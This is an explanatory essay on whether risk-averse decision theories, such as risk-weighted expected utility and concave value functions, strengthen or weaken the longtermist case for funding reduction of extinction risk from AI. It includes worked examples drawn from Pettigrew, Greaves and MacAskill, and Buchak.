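# Whether risk-averse decision theories favor reducing the risk of extinction from AI

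## The expected-value case for preventing extinction, and how a theory can be averse to risk

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest sum. Many people who apply this rule to the welfare of everyone, including future generations, conclude that donations to reduce the risk of human extinction, especially from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), do more good per dollar than almost any other donations.

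Not every decision theory centers on that rule. Some philosophers hold that a reasonable person may be averse to risk, and may prefer a guaranteed moderate good to a gamble that is somewhat better on average. Such a person might decline to fund work against extinction, because a grant would almost certainly not change whether humanity survives. But they might also fund it as a kind of insurance, because extinction may be the worst thing that could happen. To determine which reasoning is right, and for which kinds of risk aversion, we need to state both the argument for preventing extinction and the aversion exactly.

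### The argument from expected value

An *outcome* is a complete way the world could go, from beginning to end. A donor chooses between *prospects* rather than outcomes. A prospect is the set of outcomes an action could lead to, each with its probability. A theory of how to give therefore needs a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of prospects built on it.

The argument usually relies on *totalism* to rank outcomes. On this view, an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, counting everyone who ever lives and subtracting lives that are bad for those who live them. A totalist gives a child born in the year 12,000 the same weight as a child born today. More controversially, a totalist regards the absence of a happy life as a loss, even though nobody exists to miss out on it.

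The argument uses *expected value* to rank prospects. This is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 500 units of welfare, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50. Someone can accept totalism in full and still rank prospects by some other rule. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that consequentialism, the family of moral views that judge acts by the goodness of outcomes, gives the ends of moral action but leaves the choice of means open.

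The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would rank the three in that order, from best to worst, but he considered the difference between the two wars vastly greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, estimates these differences by supposing that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any given time. Peace then leads to 10^19 years of human life. A war that kills 99% of people eliminates a little under 8,000 billion of those years if the population recovers within a millennium, and a war that kills everyone eliminates more than a million times as many.

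In Pettigrew's example, a donor chooses between two charities. A donation for malaria nets has a 90% chance of saving ten children, each of whom goes on to live another 70 years, and a 10% chance of no effect, so it adds 630 life-years in expectation. The same sum given to a fund that works against extinction lowers the chance of the war that kills everyone by one in a million billion. Because at least 9 × 10^18 life-years are at stake, this donation adds about 9,000 life-years in expectation, about fourteen times as many as the nets.

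*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) is one of the leading statements of this way of thinking. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future matter more than anything else to the value of our options.

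Two hypothetical grants of equal cost illustrate the argument. Suppose that survival is worth 10^16 more units of welfare than extinction, where one unit is the welfare in a happy life of a hundred years. Ten billion people at a time would enjoy that much welfare over 100 million years, a tenth of the span that Pettigrew allows. Grant A lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million (10^-6). Grant B adds 10,000 units (10^4) for certain, whether or not humanity later dies out. It might fund a health program that benefits only people alive now.

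If p is the probability of extinction when the donor does nothing, and extinction has a value of zero, then doing nothing has an expected value of (1 − p) × 10^16. Grant A raises the probability of survival from 1 − p to 1 − p + 10^-6, which adds 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10^10 units of expected value. Grant B adds 10^4 units, so the expected gain from Grant A is a million times larger.

The comparison does not depend on the starting risk p, so someone who maximises expected value needs to know only how much the grant changes the probability of extinction. The exact figures also matter little, since A would still have the higher expected value if it lowered that probability by anything more than one in a trillion.

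All these figures are stipulated, and people who distrust the argument often distrust the assumptions behind them. In its *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford acknowledges that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on one's moral view. Extinction is a much smaller loss for someone who wants lives to go well but sees no great value in there being more of them. Someone who expects humanity's long future to be bad on balance might even consider extinction the lesser evil. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that it is not, under standard population models. None of these objections concerns risk aversion. A totalist who expects a good future and accepts every figure can still ask why a one-in-a-million change in probability should count for exactly one millionth of what is at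 stake.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew argues for a different rule using the example of Sheila. In one version, she is a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. In another, with the same numbers, she is a donor who judges outcomes by their total welfare. If she takes the safe option, exactly 49 people who would not otherwise have existed will live happy lives after her death. The risky option has a 50% chance of producing 100 such people and a 50% chance of producing none. Let each happy life count as one unit of welfare, and let N be the welfare that the world contains whatever she does.

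The safe option has an expected value of N + 49 and the risky option has one of N + 50, so to maximize expected value, Sheila should gamble. Yet Pettigrew says it seems quite rational for her to play safe. Even if she values the hundredth life as much as the first, she may give the case in which her money does nothing more weight than its 50% probability would warrant in an expected-value calculation.

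The best-developed theory that lets her do so is *risk-weighted expected utility*, or REU, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives the formula in the form that is easiest to use. Put the possible outcomes of a prospect in order from worst to best, with values v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ. Start with the value of the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to get at least. Then add each step up from one outcome to the next, weighted according to the probability of doing at least that well:

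REU = v₁ + r(P₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as v₂, P₃ the probability of one at least as good as v₃, and so on. The *risk function* r turns these probabilities into weights and so expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. It must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. Its shape is otherwise up to the chooser. If r(x) = x, each step up in value is weighted by its probability, and REU equals expected value. If r(x) = x^k with k above 1, the chooser is risk-averse, because every uncertain step up gets a weight lower than its probability, and proportionally lower for less likely steps.

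In a 2019 lecture to the Global Priorities Institute, Buchak used a gamble that yields 1, 2 or 3 units, each with a probability of one third. The chooser gets 1 unit whatever happens, with a two-thirds chance of a further unit and a one-third chance of yet another. With r(x) = x, the gamble is worth 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2. With r(x) = x^2, it is worth 1 + 4/9 + 1/9, or about 1.56.

Regrouping the same sum by outcome gives the worst result a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best one 1/9, although all three are equally probable. An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability. Getting 2 units for certain has an REU of exactly 2, so the risk-averse chooser prefers it to a gamble with the same average. As Buchak explained in the lecture, a chooser has a risk function of this bowed shape if and only if they dislike spreading value out around an unchanged average.

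Sheila's risky option yields at least N, with a one-half probability of yielding 100 units more. Its REU is therefore N + 100 × r(0.5). If r(x) = x, the REU is N + 50, so she gambles. If r(x) = x^2, it is N + 25, so she chooses to save the 49 lives instead.

N appears in both options and makes no difference to her choice. More generally, adding a fixed sum c to every outcome of a prospect raises its REU by exactly c, whatever the risk function. The order of the outcomes, their probabilities and the gaps between them stay the same, and only the starting term v₁ changes, rising by c. Grant B adds 10^4 units whether or not humanity survives, so it is worth 10^4 to every donor, from the risk-neutral to the most risk-averse. Risk aversion can therefore change which grant is better only by changing the value of grant A.

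Buchak argues in the lecture that people are free to choose r, even though expected value already takes account of every probability. She starts from the idea that practical rationality is about taking the means to one's ends. Someone may know how much she values each result, and how probable each option makes it, and still not have decided how much weight to give improving the worst case relative to improving the best case. Buchak describes this as a balance between prudence, which is making sure that things do not go too badly whatever happens, and venturesomeness, which is making sure there is some chance that they go very well. On her view, two people can strike that balance differently without either making a mistake.

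### How averse a reasonable person may be

Buchak distinguishes attitudes to risk that are rational, in the thin sense of being consistent, from those that are also reasonable. Someone so prudent that she never crosses a street may be consistent, but she is not reasonable, and neither is someone who jumps out of an aeroplane with a homemade parachute. Reasonable attitudes fall in a range between these extremes. What a risk-averse donor should do may depend on how averse she is, so it helps to attach numbers to this range.

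If r(x) = x^k, a chance p of creating 100 happy lives, with no lives created otherwise, is as good as creating 100 × p^k happy lives for certain. The table gives that number, rounded, for several values of k.

| k | 80% chance of 100 lives | 50% chance of 100 lives | 10% chance of 100 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.6 | 70 | 33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 56 | 17 | 0.3 |

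Sheila's choice of the safe 49 requires very little risk aversion, since any k above about 1.03 produces it. The aversion is noticeable at k = 1.6. A person with that exponent prefers 35 lives for certain to a 50% chance of 100, 72 to an 80% chance, and 4 to a 10% chance. Pettigrew calls such a person only moderately risk-averse, and uses this example to argue that risk-averse totalists might have to welcome extinction. The description seems fair, because Pettigrew also expects most people to find it permissible to take 30 units for certain over a 50% chance of 100, and that preference requires a k of about 1.74 or more.

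Buchak suggests a figure for the other end of the range, which Mogensen reports in a footnote. The upper limit matters to her because she thinks that anyone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude within reason. She proposes that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the bottom half of the possible outcomes as about the top half, but that this is close to the limit. In the theory, the top half gets the weight r(0.5) and the bottom half gets the rest, 1 − r(0.5), so a ratio of five to one means that r(0.5) = 1/6. Someone with this attitude would prefer 17 happy lives for certain to an even chance of 100. The power function that passes through the same point has k = log₂ 6, or about 2.6.

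That exponent represents Buchak's remark only loosely, because the remark gives the risk function's value at just one probability, one half, and many curves pass through that point. The curve x^2.6 discounts small chances very steeply, so that a 10% chance of saving 100 lives is worth about a quarter of one life. Another curve could agree with Buchak at one half and discount a chance of one tenth far less. Power functions are popular in this debate because a single number describes them, and few people have firm intuitions about how steeply to discount a chance of one in a million. A range for k from just above 1 to about 2.6 is useful for testing whether a conclusion holds under both mild and severe risk aversion, but it does not measure anyone's attitude.

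### Curved value

A totalist can also be averse to risk without a risk function. Economists have long explained caution about money by supposing that each additional dollar is worth less to its owner than the one before. Someone who values money this way will turn down a fair bet on a coin toss while still maximising the money's expected value to her, because the dollars she might lose are worth more to her than the dollars she might win.

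*Curved value* applies this idea to the world as a whole. The chooser puts total welfare through a concave function (one that always rises, but ever less steeply) and maximises the expected value of the result, so each further unit of welfare counts for less. Because the function always rises, outcomes keep the order totalism gives them, and only the ranking of gambles changes.

If the curve is the square root and the world contains nothing apart from the lives Sheila creates (N = 0), the safe option scores √49 = 7 and the risky option scores half of √100, which is 5, so she plays safe. If N is 10,000, the safe option scores √10,049, or about 100.245, and the risky option scores the average of √10,000 and √10,100, or about 100.249. She now gambles, because the curve is almost straight between 10,000 and 10,100. With curved value, her caution depends on how large the stakes are relative to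 everything else the world contains, whereas an REU chooser would make the same choice for every N.

Not all aversion to risk seems to be of this kind. If it were, Sheila could not turn down an even chance of 100 lives for the sake of 49 while believing that 100 lives are more than twice as good as 49, and there would be nothing left for a risk function to explain. The best-known evidence that some risk aversion is different is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In Mogensen's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the payoffs are as follows.

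| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1 and gamble 3 to gamble 4. No utility curve can produce both preferences. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so they cancel out of each comparison of expectations, whatever a million dollars is worth. Both comparisons then come down to the same choice between $5 million on ten of the remaining tickets with nothing on the last, and $1 million on all eleven. Anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility and prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1 must therefore prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3.

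REU avoids this difficulty. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the chooser, and r(x) = x^2. REU then ranks gamble 2 (worth 1) above gamble 1 (about 0.99), and gamble 3 (0.02) above gamble 4 (about 0.012). It gives an added chance of getting nothing more weight when the alternative is a certain $1 million than when getting nothing is already likely.

The two kinds of aversion are therefore different, at least as accounts of what people prefer. It is harder to say whether the Allais preferences are rational. Mogensen mentions a long-standing reply that the payoffs in the table omit regret. A person who draws ticket 100 in gamble 1 gets nothing and also regrets passing up a certain million. Once regret is part of the outcome, the preferences no longer conflict with maximising an expectation. This reply has some force for a person gambling with her own money, but it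 is less obvious what would correspond to regret when the prize is the welfare of people who do not yet exist.

Sheila might be averse to risk about how good the world as a whole turns out to be (*outcome risk aversion*), or about how much better or worse her own gift makes the world (*difference-making risk aversion*). As long as N is certain, REU gives her the same answer either way. But when extinction is possible, N is far from certain, and the two kinds of risk aversion can lead her to rank the same two grants in opposite orders.

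## When extinction is the worst that can happen

Many people who want to do as much good as possible give to poverty relief even when they accept that work against extinction would do more good in expectation. They often explain this by saying that they are averse to risk. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe this pattern from anecdotal experience and reply that the explanation works only for difference-making risk aversion, not for aversion to risk about the total value in the world.

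Hilary Greaves had already drawn this contrast in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published as *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). She said that a donor who wants to be sure of making some difference should avoid extinction work, because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of determining whether extinction happens. But people normally use "risk aversion" to mean aversion to risk about how much value the universe contains. Someone who is risk-averse in that sense puts more emphasis on avoiding very bad outcomes than a risk-neutral person does, and so should be keener to prevent extinction. Wiblin suggested that this was because extinction makes such a large difference to total value. Greaves answered that the argument works even if the difference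 is small, as long as premature extinction is "the worst of the two outcomes."

Greaves and MacAskill take the same view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They conclude that if the right way to rank prospects is risk-averse, this seems to strengthen their case, because the projects they discuss reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a footnote, they mention both curved value and REU, and add that the differences between them don't matter for the paper's purposes.

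Risk aversion does not always make preventing extinction more valuable, although the argument that it does is appealing, since risk aversion gives bad outcomes extra weight and extinction is the bad outcome. The exceptions arise for different reasons under the two theories.

### Two outcomes and a risk function

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, extinction with a value of zero and survival with a value of V. From here on, let p be the probability of survival. The chooser is sure of getting at least zero and has a probability p of getting V more, so the REU of doing nothing is r(p) × V.

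A grant that lowers the probability of extinction by a small amount d raises the probability of survival to p + d. It therefore adds

[r(p + d) − r(p)] × V ≈ r′(p) × d × V

where r′(p) is the slope of the risk function at p. For a risk-neutral chooser the slope is 1 everywhere, and the grant is worth d × V, its expected value. For anyone else, r′(p) is the factor by which her attitude to risk multiplies the value of the grant.

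If r(x) = x^2, the slope at p is 2p. When the probability of survival is 0.9, the slope is 1.8, so grant A, which lowers extinction risk by one in a million, is worth 1.8 × 10^10 units of welfare instead of 10^10. When the probability is 0.2, the slope is 0.4 and the same grant is worth 4 × 10^9. Risk aversion raises the grant's value in the first case and lowers it in the second, although extinction is the worst outcome in both.

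The informal argument rests on how much weight extinction has, but the value of a grant depends on how much of that weight it removes. Extinction gets a weight of 1 − r(p), where p is the probability of avoiding it. With r(x) = x^2, the weight is 0.19 when the probability of extinction is 0.1 and 0.96 when it is 0.8, so risk aversion does give extinction extra weight in both cases. But a small grant changes the probability only slightly, so the weight it removes depends on how fast the weight changes at that point. When extinction is already likely, it has nearly all the weight, and lowering its probability a little barely reduces that weight.

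Other risk-averse functions behave the same way as squaring. Any risk function rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does, so its average slope is 1. A risk-averse chooser's function is convex, which makes it flatter than average where survival is unlikely and steeper than average where survival is likely. Greaves's conclusion holds without qualification for a project that would remove the risk entirely. If the probability of survival starts at p, such a project is worth (1 − r(p)) × V, which is always more than its expected value of (1 − p) × V. For example, if p is 0.2, a chooser with r(x) = x^2 values removing the risk at 0.96 V, while a risk-neutral chooser values it at 0.8 V. Most of the value for the risk-averse chooser comes from the later increases in the probability of survival. Donors, however, are usually offered only a small reduction from the current level of risk.

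For r(x) = x^k, the slope is k × p^(k−1), and it equals 1 when

p = k^(−1/(k−1))

Risk aversion makes a small reduction in extinction risk more valuable when the probability of survival is above this level, and less valuable when it is below. The table gives the switching point and the factor for three of the exponents from the previous section.

| k | Switching point | Factor at p = 0.99 | Factor at p = 0.9 | Factor at p = 0.5 | Factor at p = 0.2 |
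|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.46 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2.6 | 0.55 | 2.56 | 2.20 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

For values of k barely above 1, the switching point is about 0.37. Risk aversion therefore gives donors a reason to care more about extinction if they think humanity will probably survive, and less if they think it is probably doomed. For the pessimist, survival is an unlikely good outcome, and a risk-averse donor gives less weight than a risk-neutral one to making such an outcome slightly more likely.

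None of these factors puts grant B ahead of grant A in the standard comparison. Grant B is still worth 10^4, a millionth of what A was worth before any adjustment for risk. Even with k = 2.6, B ranks above A only if the probability of survival is below about one in ten thousand.

The factors matter more when two options have similar expected benefits. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. On their most cautious estimate of the number of future people, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics adds 0.02 lives in expectation, and each $100 spent on Spaceguard, NASA's search for large asteroids near the Earth, added 0.05. If the benefit of the nets is certain and r(x) = x^2, pandemic preparation rises to 0.036 lives at p = 0.9, which is more than the nets save. At p = 0.2, Spaceguard falls to 0.02, which is less. Their estimate for AI safety, on the same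 cautious population figure, is the equivalent of 100 lives per $100, and no factor in the table could bring that below the figure for nets.

More risk aversion does not always mean more support for preventing extinction, even when survival is likely. At p = 0.9, the factor peaks at about 3.9 near k = 9.5, then declines, and falls below 1 at about k = 35. Grant B overtakes grant A at roughly k = 180. Buchak suggests that the limit for a reasonable person is near 2.6, far below these values, but they show the effect of extreme risk aversion. As k grows, the chooser gives more weight to the worst possible outcome, and in the limit considers nothing else. Grant A leaves extinction possible and as bad as before, whereas grant B makes the world that ends in extinction better by 10,000 units. Like ordinary insurance, grant B provides a benefit when the bad event occurs.

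### Large futures that are unlikely even if humanity survives

The model treats survival as a single outcome worth V, but the estimates used to argue for preventing extinction average over very different futures. Much of that average can come from enormous but improbable futures.

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future beings. Their main estimate is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and digital minds. They also give a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, because they sympathize with the worry that using the main estimate alone would make the argument depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth. A credence of one in a billion that biological humans will spread through the Solar System is enough to produce the low estimate, so that scenario must contain about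 10^27 lives.

Expected value treats a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^27 lives as exactly as good as a guarantee of 10^18. REU does not. With more than two outcomes, the same derivation applies to each step up in value:

gain ≈ the sum, over all steps, of r′(Pᵢ) × (the grant's increase in Pᵢ) × (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of reaching at least step i. The risk function is therefore steep at Pᵢ if humanity will probably reach step i, and nearly flat there if humanity will almost certainly not reach it.

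Suppose that humanity has a 0.9 probability of surviving, which would bring at least 10^14 lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, which would bring 10^27. Suppose also that a grant lowers extinction risk by one in a million and raises the probability of every surviving future in proportion. In expectation, the possibility of settling the Solar System adds about a trillion lives to the grant's value, and the Earthbound future adds 100 million. With r(x) = x^2, the first contribution falls to about 2,000 and the second rises to 180 million. Greaves and MacAskill do not give these figures, which are calculated here from their inputs.

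Risk aversion has raised the value of the probable part of the future, as Greaves expected, but has nearly eliminated the value of the improbable part, which supplied almost all of the expected value. If one life counts as one unit, the grant still beats a certain 10,000 units, but its lead has dropped from about 100 million to one to about 18,000 to one. A risk-averse totalist who supports preventing extinction should rest her case on a future of moderate size that humanity has a good chance of reaching. If someone's case depends on galaxies of digital minds that she considers very unlikely, outcome risk aversion weakens it, even though every future in the calculation is better than extinction.

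### Curved value and a benefit that arrives either way

In a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge strong objections to curved value but set them aside to see what would follow. They argue that a concave function makes it more important to avoid outcomes with much lower welfare, such as early extinction, than to improve outcomes that are already very good, for example by handing out bed nets in a world where extinction is very far off.

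That comparison is correct, but bed nets, like grant B, also help people in a world where extinction is close.

A numerical example shows how much this second world matters. Suppose that humanity has a 0.9 probability of surviving, and that total welfare, W, will be 10^16 units if it survives and 10^10 if it does not. The lower figure is roughly one happy life for each of the ten billion people who might be alive at extinction. Grant A raises the probability of survival by 10^-6, so it adds 10^-6 × [u(10^16) − u(10^10)], where u is the curve. Grant B adds 10^4 units to W whether or not humanity survives, so its value is the average of the two resulting increases in u, weighted by 0.9 for survival and 0.1 for extinction.

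The next table compares the grants for four curves. The last column shows A's lead if B's benefit arrived only in the world that survives, as in the bed-net example. All the figures are new calculations from assumed totals, not published estimates, and the grants' values can be compared only within a row.

| Curve u(W) | Value of grant A | Value of grant B | A's lead | A's lead if B pays only with survival |
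|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (linear) | 10^10 | 10^4 | 1,000,000 | 1.1 million |
| √W | 99.9 | 0.00505 | 20,000 | 2.2 million |
| natural logarithm of W | 1.38 × 10^-5 | 1.00 × 10^-7 | 140 | 15 million |
| −1/W | 10^-16 | 10^-17 | 10 | 1.1 trillion |

The last column supports Greaves and MacAskill's claim about their example: if the only alternative is to improve a world that is already flourishing, a more concave curve makes preventing extinction look better. The trend reverses in the column before it, where B's benefit also reaches the world that ends early, and A's lead falls from a million to ten.

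The lead shrinks because the world that ends early has little welfare, and a concave curve puts a high value on each additional unit there. One more unit is worth a thousand times as much in that world as in the surviving one under the square root, a million times as much under the logarithm, and a trillion times as much under −1/W. Nearly all of grant B's value under these three curves therefore comes from the 10% chance of extinction, compared with only a tenth under the linear curve.

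Grant A loses as well, because the curve shrinks the differences in value between large futures. Under the logarithm, every doubling of total welfare is equally valuable, so going from 10^10 to 2 × 10^10 is worth as much as going from 5 × 10^15 to 10^16. Under −1/W, that first doubling already achieves half of all the improvement that any future, however vast, could bring. Few totalists would readily adopt such a curve, because it means giving up the idea that an enormous future is enormously more valuable than a large one, which is what made extinction seem so much worse than other disasters.

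With curved value, A's lead over B also depends on the probability of survival, p, but for a different reason than under REU. A risk function changes the value of grant A as p changes and leaves grant B at 10^4. A curve changes the value of B and leaves A the same for every p, because the chooser still multiplies by probabilities in the ordinary way. Under the logarithm, A's lead is about 1,400 when p is 0.99. It is about 17 when p is 0.2, because the scarce world in which B does so much good is then the likely one. Under −1/W, the leads are 100 and 1.25.

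So in both theories, unlike in expected value theory, the strength of the case for grant A depends on how likely extinction is, and a pessimist has less reason to favor A. The difference that Greaves and MacAskill set aside as unimportant is still large. At p = 0.9, risk functions in the reasonable range roughly double the value of grant A, while fairly ordinary curves divide its lead by factors between 50 and 100,000.

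Even so, A stays ahead in every row. The two grants would be level at p = 0.9 only if the curve were about as severe as −1/W^10. A's lead depends on the generous assumption that it lowers extinction risk by one in a million. If the reduction were one in a hundred million, A would still be slightly ahead under the logarithm, but B would be ahead by ten to one under −1/W.

### The past and negative totals

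These leads are sensitive to the amount of past welfare, which doesn't affect the choice between the grants under expected value or REU. Totalism counts everyone who ever lives, including the dead, so the curve should apply to a total that includes past welfare. The calculation above allows for almost none.

Suppose the past contributed 10^12 units of welfare to both outcomes. Extinction would then leave a total of about 10^12 units instead of 10^10, so an added unit would be worth correspondingly less. Under the logarithm, A's lead rises from 140 to about 9,300. With 10^14 units of past welfare, the lead is about 420,000. With 10^16, it reaches 1.3 million, slightly higher than the linear figure, and it falls back toward a million as past welfare increases further.

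The overshoot occurs because the curve bends only gently between the two outcomes when the past is at least as large as the future at stake. A gentle curve favors preventing extinction when survival is more likely than not, as the risk function x^2 does. A strong bend would weaken the case for preventing extinction, because it would make the certain benefit very valuable in the world that ends early.

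It seems odd that a donor should need to know how well people lived in the Bronze Age before deciding whether to fund work to reduce extinction risk. Past animal welfare makes the problem worse, since its total could be huge and might well be negative.

A totalist who thinks that total welfare might be negative needs a different curve. Negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm, and −1/W is undefined at zero and ranks every world of net misery above every happy one. One candidate is −e^(−aW), where e is about 2.718 and a larger a means more aversion to risk. It is defined for every total, and past welfare does not affect the comparison between the two grants, since it multiplies the value of both by the same factor.

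With this curve and p = 0.9, grant A's lead is about 1.5 million when a is 10^-16, which makes the curve bend moderately between extinction and survival. The lead falls to 10,000 when a is 10^-13, and to 10 when a is 10^-10. Curved value therefore supports preventing extinction when the curvature is moderate but not when it is severe, and the problem of negative totals does not change that pattern.

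Greaves and MacAskill extend their remarks on risk aversion, with small modifications, to *ex post* prioritarianism. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and the *ex post* version is based on how people's lives actually turn out rather than on their prospects. This view also uses a concave curve, but applies it to each person's welfare before adding up the results. A future with a million times as many equally happy people therefore still counts for a million times as much, which it would not if the curve applied to the world's total. The future does count for somewhat less if its people are much better off than the poor are today. Under a square root, someone with a hundred times another person's welfare counts for only ten times as much. That discount is small compared with a millionfold lead, so prioritarianism weakens the case for grant A less than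 the steeper curves in the table do.

### Nothing below extinction

Every calculation so far has assumed that no future in which humanity survives is worse than extinction. The argument from expected value needs only a weaker assumption. Greaves and MacAskill assume that future people will have lives of significantly positive welfare on average, which can be true even if some possible futures are terrible.

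Under risk-averse decision theories, the value of an option depends on how its possible outcomes rank as well as on their average, with extra weight given to the worst ones. If humanity could survive into a future worse than extinction, then extinction is not the worst outcome, and a grant that makes survival more likely may also make the worst outcome more likely. This is why Pettigrew concludes in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that risk-sensitive theories sometimes recommend bringing extinction about sooner.

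## When survival could be worse than extinction

Pettigrew offers this conclusion as a challenge to longtermism, not as a plan of action. In the version of his argument published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024, he keeps the probabilities and values with which expected value favors preventing extinction, and changes only the decision rule. He had already rejected the conclusion in an early popular version, Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), where he wrote that people like him must find where the argument fails. His model is small enough to solve by hand, so readers can check which of its numbers lead to the conclusion.

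### Four futures and two charities

A donor with a large sum of money has three options. She can keep the money. She can give it to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction. Or she can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity that works toward a peaceful and painless end for humanity. One unit of value is now a year of human life at a level of extraordinary pleasure. Pettigrew allows for four futures, with these values and probabilities if the donor keeps her money:

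| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10^19 | 10^-5 |
| Mediocre | A long history of mostly middling lives, or a shorter and happier one | 10^11 | about 0.99 |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10^4 | 10^-2 |
| Long miserable | Ten billion people at a time suffer unremittingly for a billion years | −10^19 | 10^-7 |

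Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so he gives the long miserable future and the long happy one values of equal size and opposite sign. He also assumes that the happy future is a hundred times more likely, as a concession to longtermists, who often point to the large rise in average human well-being over the past thousand years and expect it to continue.

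Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 10^-5. (Pettigrew also calls this "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use one in 100,000.) The other three futures keep the same relative probabilities, so a gift to the Happy Future Fund multiplies the probability of each by about 1.00001. The gift therefore makes both a wonderful future and a terrible one slightly more likely.

Despite this side effect, the gift to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value, while a gift to the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about a billion. For comparison, Pettigrew notes that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life, and those years would be less good than those in the long happy future.

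### Where the reversal comes from

Suppose that the donor ranks prospects by REU with r(x) = x^1.5. The worst of the four outcomes is now the long miserable future, not extinction. Its weight rises from 1 in 10^7 to 1.5 in 10^7. The weight of the best outcome, the long happy future, falls from 1 in 10^5 to about 3 in 10^8. The miserable future therefore has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely.

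The next table breaks the value of a gift to the Happy Future Fund into its parts, in millions of units.

| Effect of the gift | Expected value | REU with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher chance of the long happy future | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Higher chance of the long miserable future | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Higher chance of getting at least the mediocre future | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

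Because the changes in probability are tiny, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation has almost exactly the opposite effects of a gift to the Happy Future Fund, so it is worth about 8.9 million units to this donor. She ranks it first, followed by saving the hundred children, keeping the money, and giving to the Happy Future Fund. She would also prefer certain extinction, worth 10,000 units, to the future humanity faces if she keeps the money, which has an REU of about minus 1.1 trillion units.

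The table suggests that this happens mainly because she values utopia so little, at less than a two-hundredth of what it is worth to a risk-neutral donor. Her aversion to dystopia is much less extreme. She counts the added risk of misery at only one and a half times its expected harm, and under a power function that multiple can never exceed k. In the previous section, she discounted the one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System in the same way, which shrank a large lead. This time the discounted benefit is weighed against an even less likely disaster, and REU never discounts the worst outcome for being improbable.

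### The break-even exponent

We can measure how much risk aversion the reversal needs by finding the *break-even exponent*, the k at which the donor is indifferent between lowering extinction risk and leaving it alone. Pettigrew does not calculate it, and the derivation below is new.

Let p now stand for the probability of the long happy future and s for the probability of the long miserable one. Let their values be V and −V, and ignore the mediocre future for the moment. A gift that prevents extinction multiplies both probabilities by 1 + ε, where ε is small. By the step formula from the previous section, the higher chance of happiness is worth

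r′(p) × εp × V = kε × p^k × V

The higher chance of misery costs r′(1 − s) × εs × V. Because s is tiny, the slope of the risk function at 1 − s is almost exactly k, so the cost is about

kε × s × V

The two amounts are equal when p^k = s. Taking logarithms gives the break-even exponent:

k* = ln(s) / ln(p)

With Pettigrew's probabilities, the threshold exponent is 7/5, or 1.4. Including the mediocre future raises it slightly, to about 1.41. A donor with a lower exponent should fund the prevention of extinction, and a donor with a higher one should prefer that humanity end. Buchak's remark suggests an upper limit near 2.6 for reasonable people, so most of the reasonable range is above the threshold and counts against the longtermist case for preventing extinction.

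The size of the gift and the value of the two extreme futures have both dropped out of the formula. So has the probability of extinction. Only p and s remain, and it helps to separate how they compare with each other from how small they are:

k* = 1 + ln(p/s) / ln(1/p)

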